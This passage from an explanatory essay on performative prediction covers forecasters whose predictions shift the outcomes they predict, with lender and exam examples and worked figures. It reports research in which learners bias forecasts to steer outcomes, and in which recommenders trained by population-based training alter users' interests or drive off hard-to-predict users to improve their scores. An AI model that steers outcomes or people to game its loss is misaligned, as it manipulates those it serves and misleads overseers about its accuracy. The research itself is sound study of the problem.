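Neither task lets the model change the outcome's variance, so these experiments can't show whether the two-stage method would reduce it. The tested version also models influence purely as a shift. Like the festival's forecaster that assumed a constant spread, a lender using this version on the borrower with b = 0.7 and a = 0.1 would publish the honest forecast of 0.7. If the second stage instead modeled yes-or-no outcomes, the lender would publish 0.725 (both results are derived here).

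### Learning the biased optimum from scratch

Tsoy and colleagues simulated learners whose model of the outcomes does allow the variance to change. In one simulation, the learner makes a single forecast per episode, observes 100 outcomes after each forecast, and receives its score after people have reacted. It is given that the response is a straight line and that one episode doesn't affect the next, but it has to learn a and b, whose true values are a = 0.15 and b = 0.7.

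One forecast value isn't enough to separate the baseline from the forecast's influence. If 75 of 100 events happen after a forecast of 1, the baseline could be 0.75 with no influence, or lower with some influence. The learner keeps every pair of baseline and influence values that fits the data almost as well as the best pair. It then publishes the forecast that would have the lowest loss if the most favourable of these pairs were correct. If that pair is wrong, the resulting outcomes help to rule it out.

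This rule makes the learner start with a forecast of 0 or 1, since only those forecasts could have zero loss (derived here). After some episodes of exploration, its forecasts converged to the theoretical optimum. For these values, the optimum is to publish a forecast of 74.3% for an event that then happens 70.6% of the time (calculated here from the paper's formula).

The simulation described earlier, which starts with four extreme forecasts, uses the same b and a. However, it has no final period, and it gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before. Its learner also has to find out how much each period's probability depends on the previous one.

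Biasing a single forecast reduces the expected loss by only about 0.0013, on a loss of 0.21 (calculated here). Both learners can still find the biased forecast because they estimate how the outcome responds to the forecast instead of comparing scores.

The learner in these simulations tries to minimize its loss after people react, so the simulations don't show whether a learner without that objective would also steer outcomes. It also learns from the same population that it later influences. Rodemann and colleagues study cases where the two populations differ, such as an app that learns from existing users and then makes predictions for new ones. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population moves against them.

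Suppose existing users have b = 0.7 and a = 0.4, but new users have a = −0.4. A forecaster trained only on existing users would publish 1, and its expected loss on those users would be 0.18. Among new users, the event would then happen only 42% of the time, and the loss would be 0.58. A forecast of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.27 among new users (calculated here).

### Steering that nobody asked for

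In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a predictor could start to influence its own data without any change to its loss. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own predictions or behaviour. They call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

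In the simplest test, the learner receives no inputs. At each step, it predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, and its loss is the mean squared error. The best prediction for that step is therefore 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of varying.

If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to its error but removes the first number's error of 1, which lowers the total to 1.25 (calculated here). The false prediction reduces the error only at later steps.

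Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent passed the test, which fits the analysis above, because each update uses only the current step's errors. They then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of each interval.

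Population-based training often failed the test, even though every learner still trained on the same loss, because its selection step compared losses that included the effects of earlier predictions, as a derivative-free search does. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 just before the selection step had an easier number to predict, and so a better chance of being copied.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of content recommendation, where a system can improve its score by changing users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Recommenders that used population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. They also changed the user base more for the same level of performance. The researchers emphasize that they built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it doesn't show how strong the effect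 would be with real users.

One proposed remedy was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier predictions. This worked in simple tests but not in a recommendation simulation.

A company could produce the same kind of selection without population-based training. Suppose a lender tries two forecasting models, one that forecasts 0.7 and one that forecasts certain default, on separate groups of borrowers with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4, and keeps the one with the lower loss. With about 200 borrowers in each group, the second model's advantage of 0.03 is as large as its standard error. If the lender compared both models on old data instead, the model that forecasts 0.7 would have the lower expected loss, 0.21 against 0.30 (calculated here). At a = 0.1, it would take about 300,000 events per forecast to distinguish 0.7 from 0.725, as calculated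 earlier, so this kind of selection is much weaker when influence is weak.

A brief search found no comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026. The recent simulations by Tsoy and colleagues test a learner designed to account for its influence. The direct evidence that selection can produce such behaviour without its being designed in therefore dates from 2020 and comes from small simulated environments.

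### Accurate forecasts for any response

Retraining can fail to find an accurate forecast if the outcome responds steeply to the forecast or jumps as the forecast changes. Perdomo (2025) proves that other procedures can find accurate forecasts efficiently however the outcomes react, provided that the outcomes stay within a fixed range and the forecaster may randomize.

His standard of accuracy uses a collection of tests, each of which weights people or forecasts differently. A predictor passes a test if its weighted errors average nearly zero. If the only test weights everyone equally, useless forecasts can easily pass. For borrowers with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4, a lender could forecast certain default for a random 70% and certain repayment for the rest. The average forecast and the default rate would both be 70%, although 18% of the first group would repay and 42% of the second would default.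 These forecasts would fail a second test that weights each error by the forecast. When borrowers respond to forecasts in this way, only a constant forecast of 0.7 passes both tests (calculated here).

Perdomo finds such predictors with algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome. These algorithms track past errors and choose each forecast so that the errors cancel over time. They also work when the outcome reacts to the forecast, because an opponent could have chosen that same outcome. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n earlier prediction rules at random for each forecast. Its remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for many useful collections of tests.

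The method doesn't require a smooth response, so it also works when people act on thresholds. Perdomo's example is school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed value. In the earlier example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, a forecaster can randomize evenly between one half and a number just below it. Its forecasts are then right on average, and its loss is about 0.25 instead of 1 (calculated here).

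Perdomo also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a predictor that passes suitable tests is performatively stable relative to a chosen class of models, up to a small error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor is optimal. These algorithms correct errors in their forecasts, and that process doesn't move them from an accurate forecast to a less accurate one that makes outcomes more predictable.

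An accurate predictor can still influence outcomes a great deal. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only its forecasts and the resulting data might conclude that it was just very good at predicting.

He doesn't think accuracy is enough to make such predictors desirable. He concludes that a good predictor must also steer the data, because an accurate forecaster has the highest possible loss in his example from the opening section. But this conclusion assumes that squared loss measures how good a predictor is, and squared loss rates forecasts of 0 and 1 equally in that example. If the event were a student passing an exam, a forecast of 0 would make nearly every student fail, and a forecast of 1 would make nearly every student pass.

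Perdomo acknowledges that part of the answer is to reconsider the loss, and mentions one that rewards the forecaster when a particular outcome happens. A lender rewarded only for repayment would forecast a default risk of zero for the borrower with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4. The lower interest rate would reduce the actual risk from 70% to 42%, whereas minimizing squared loss would raise it to 82%. But the forecast would be 42 percentage points too low (calculated here), and the lender would have no reason under this loss to correct it.
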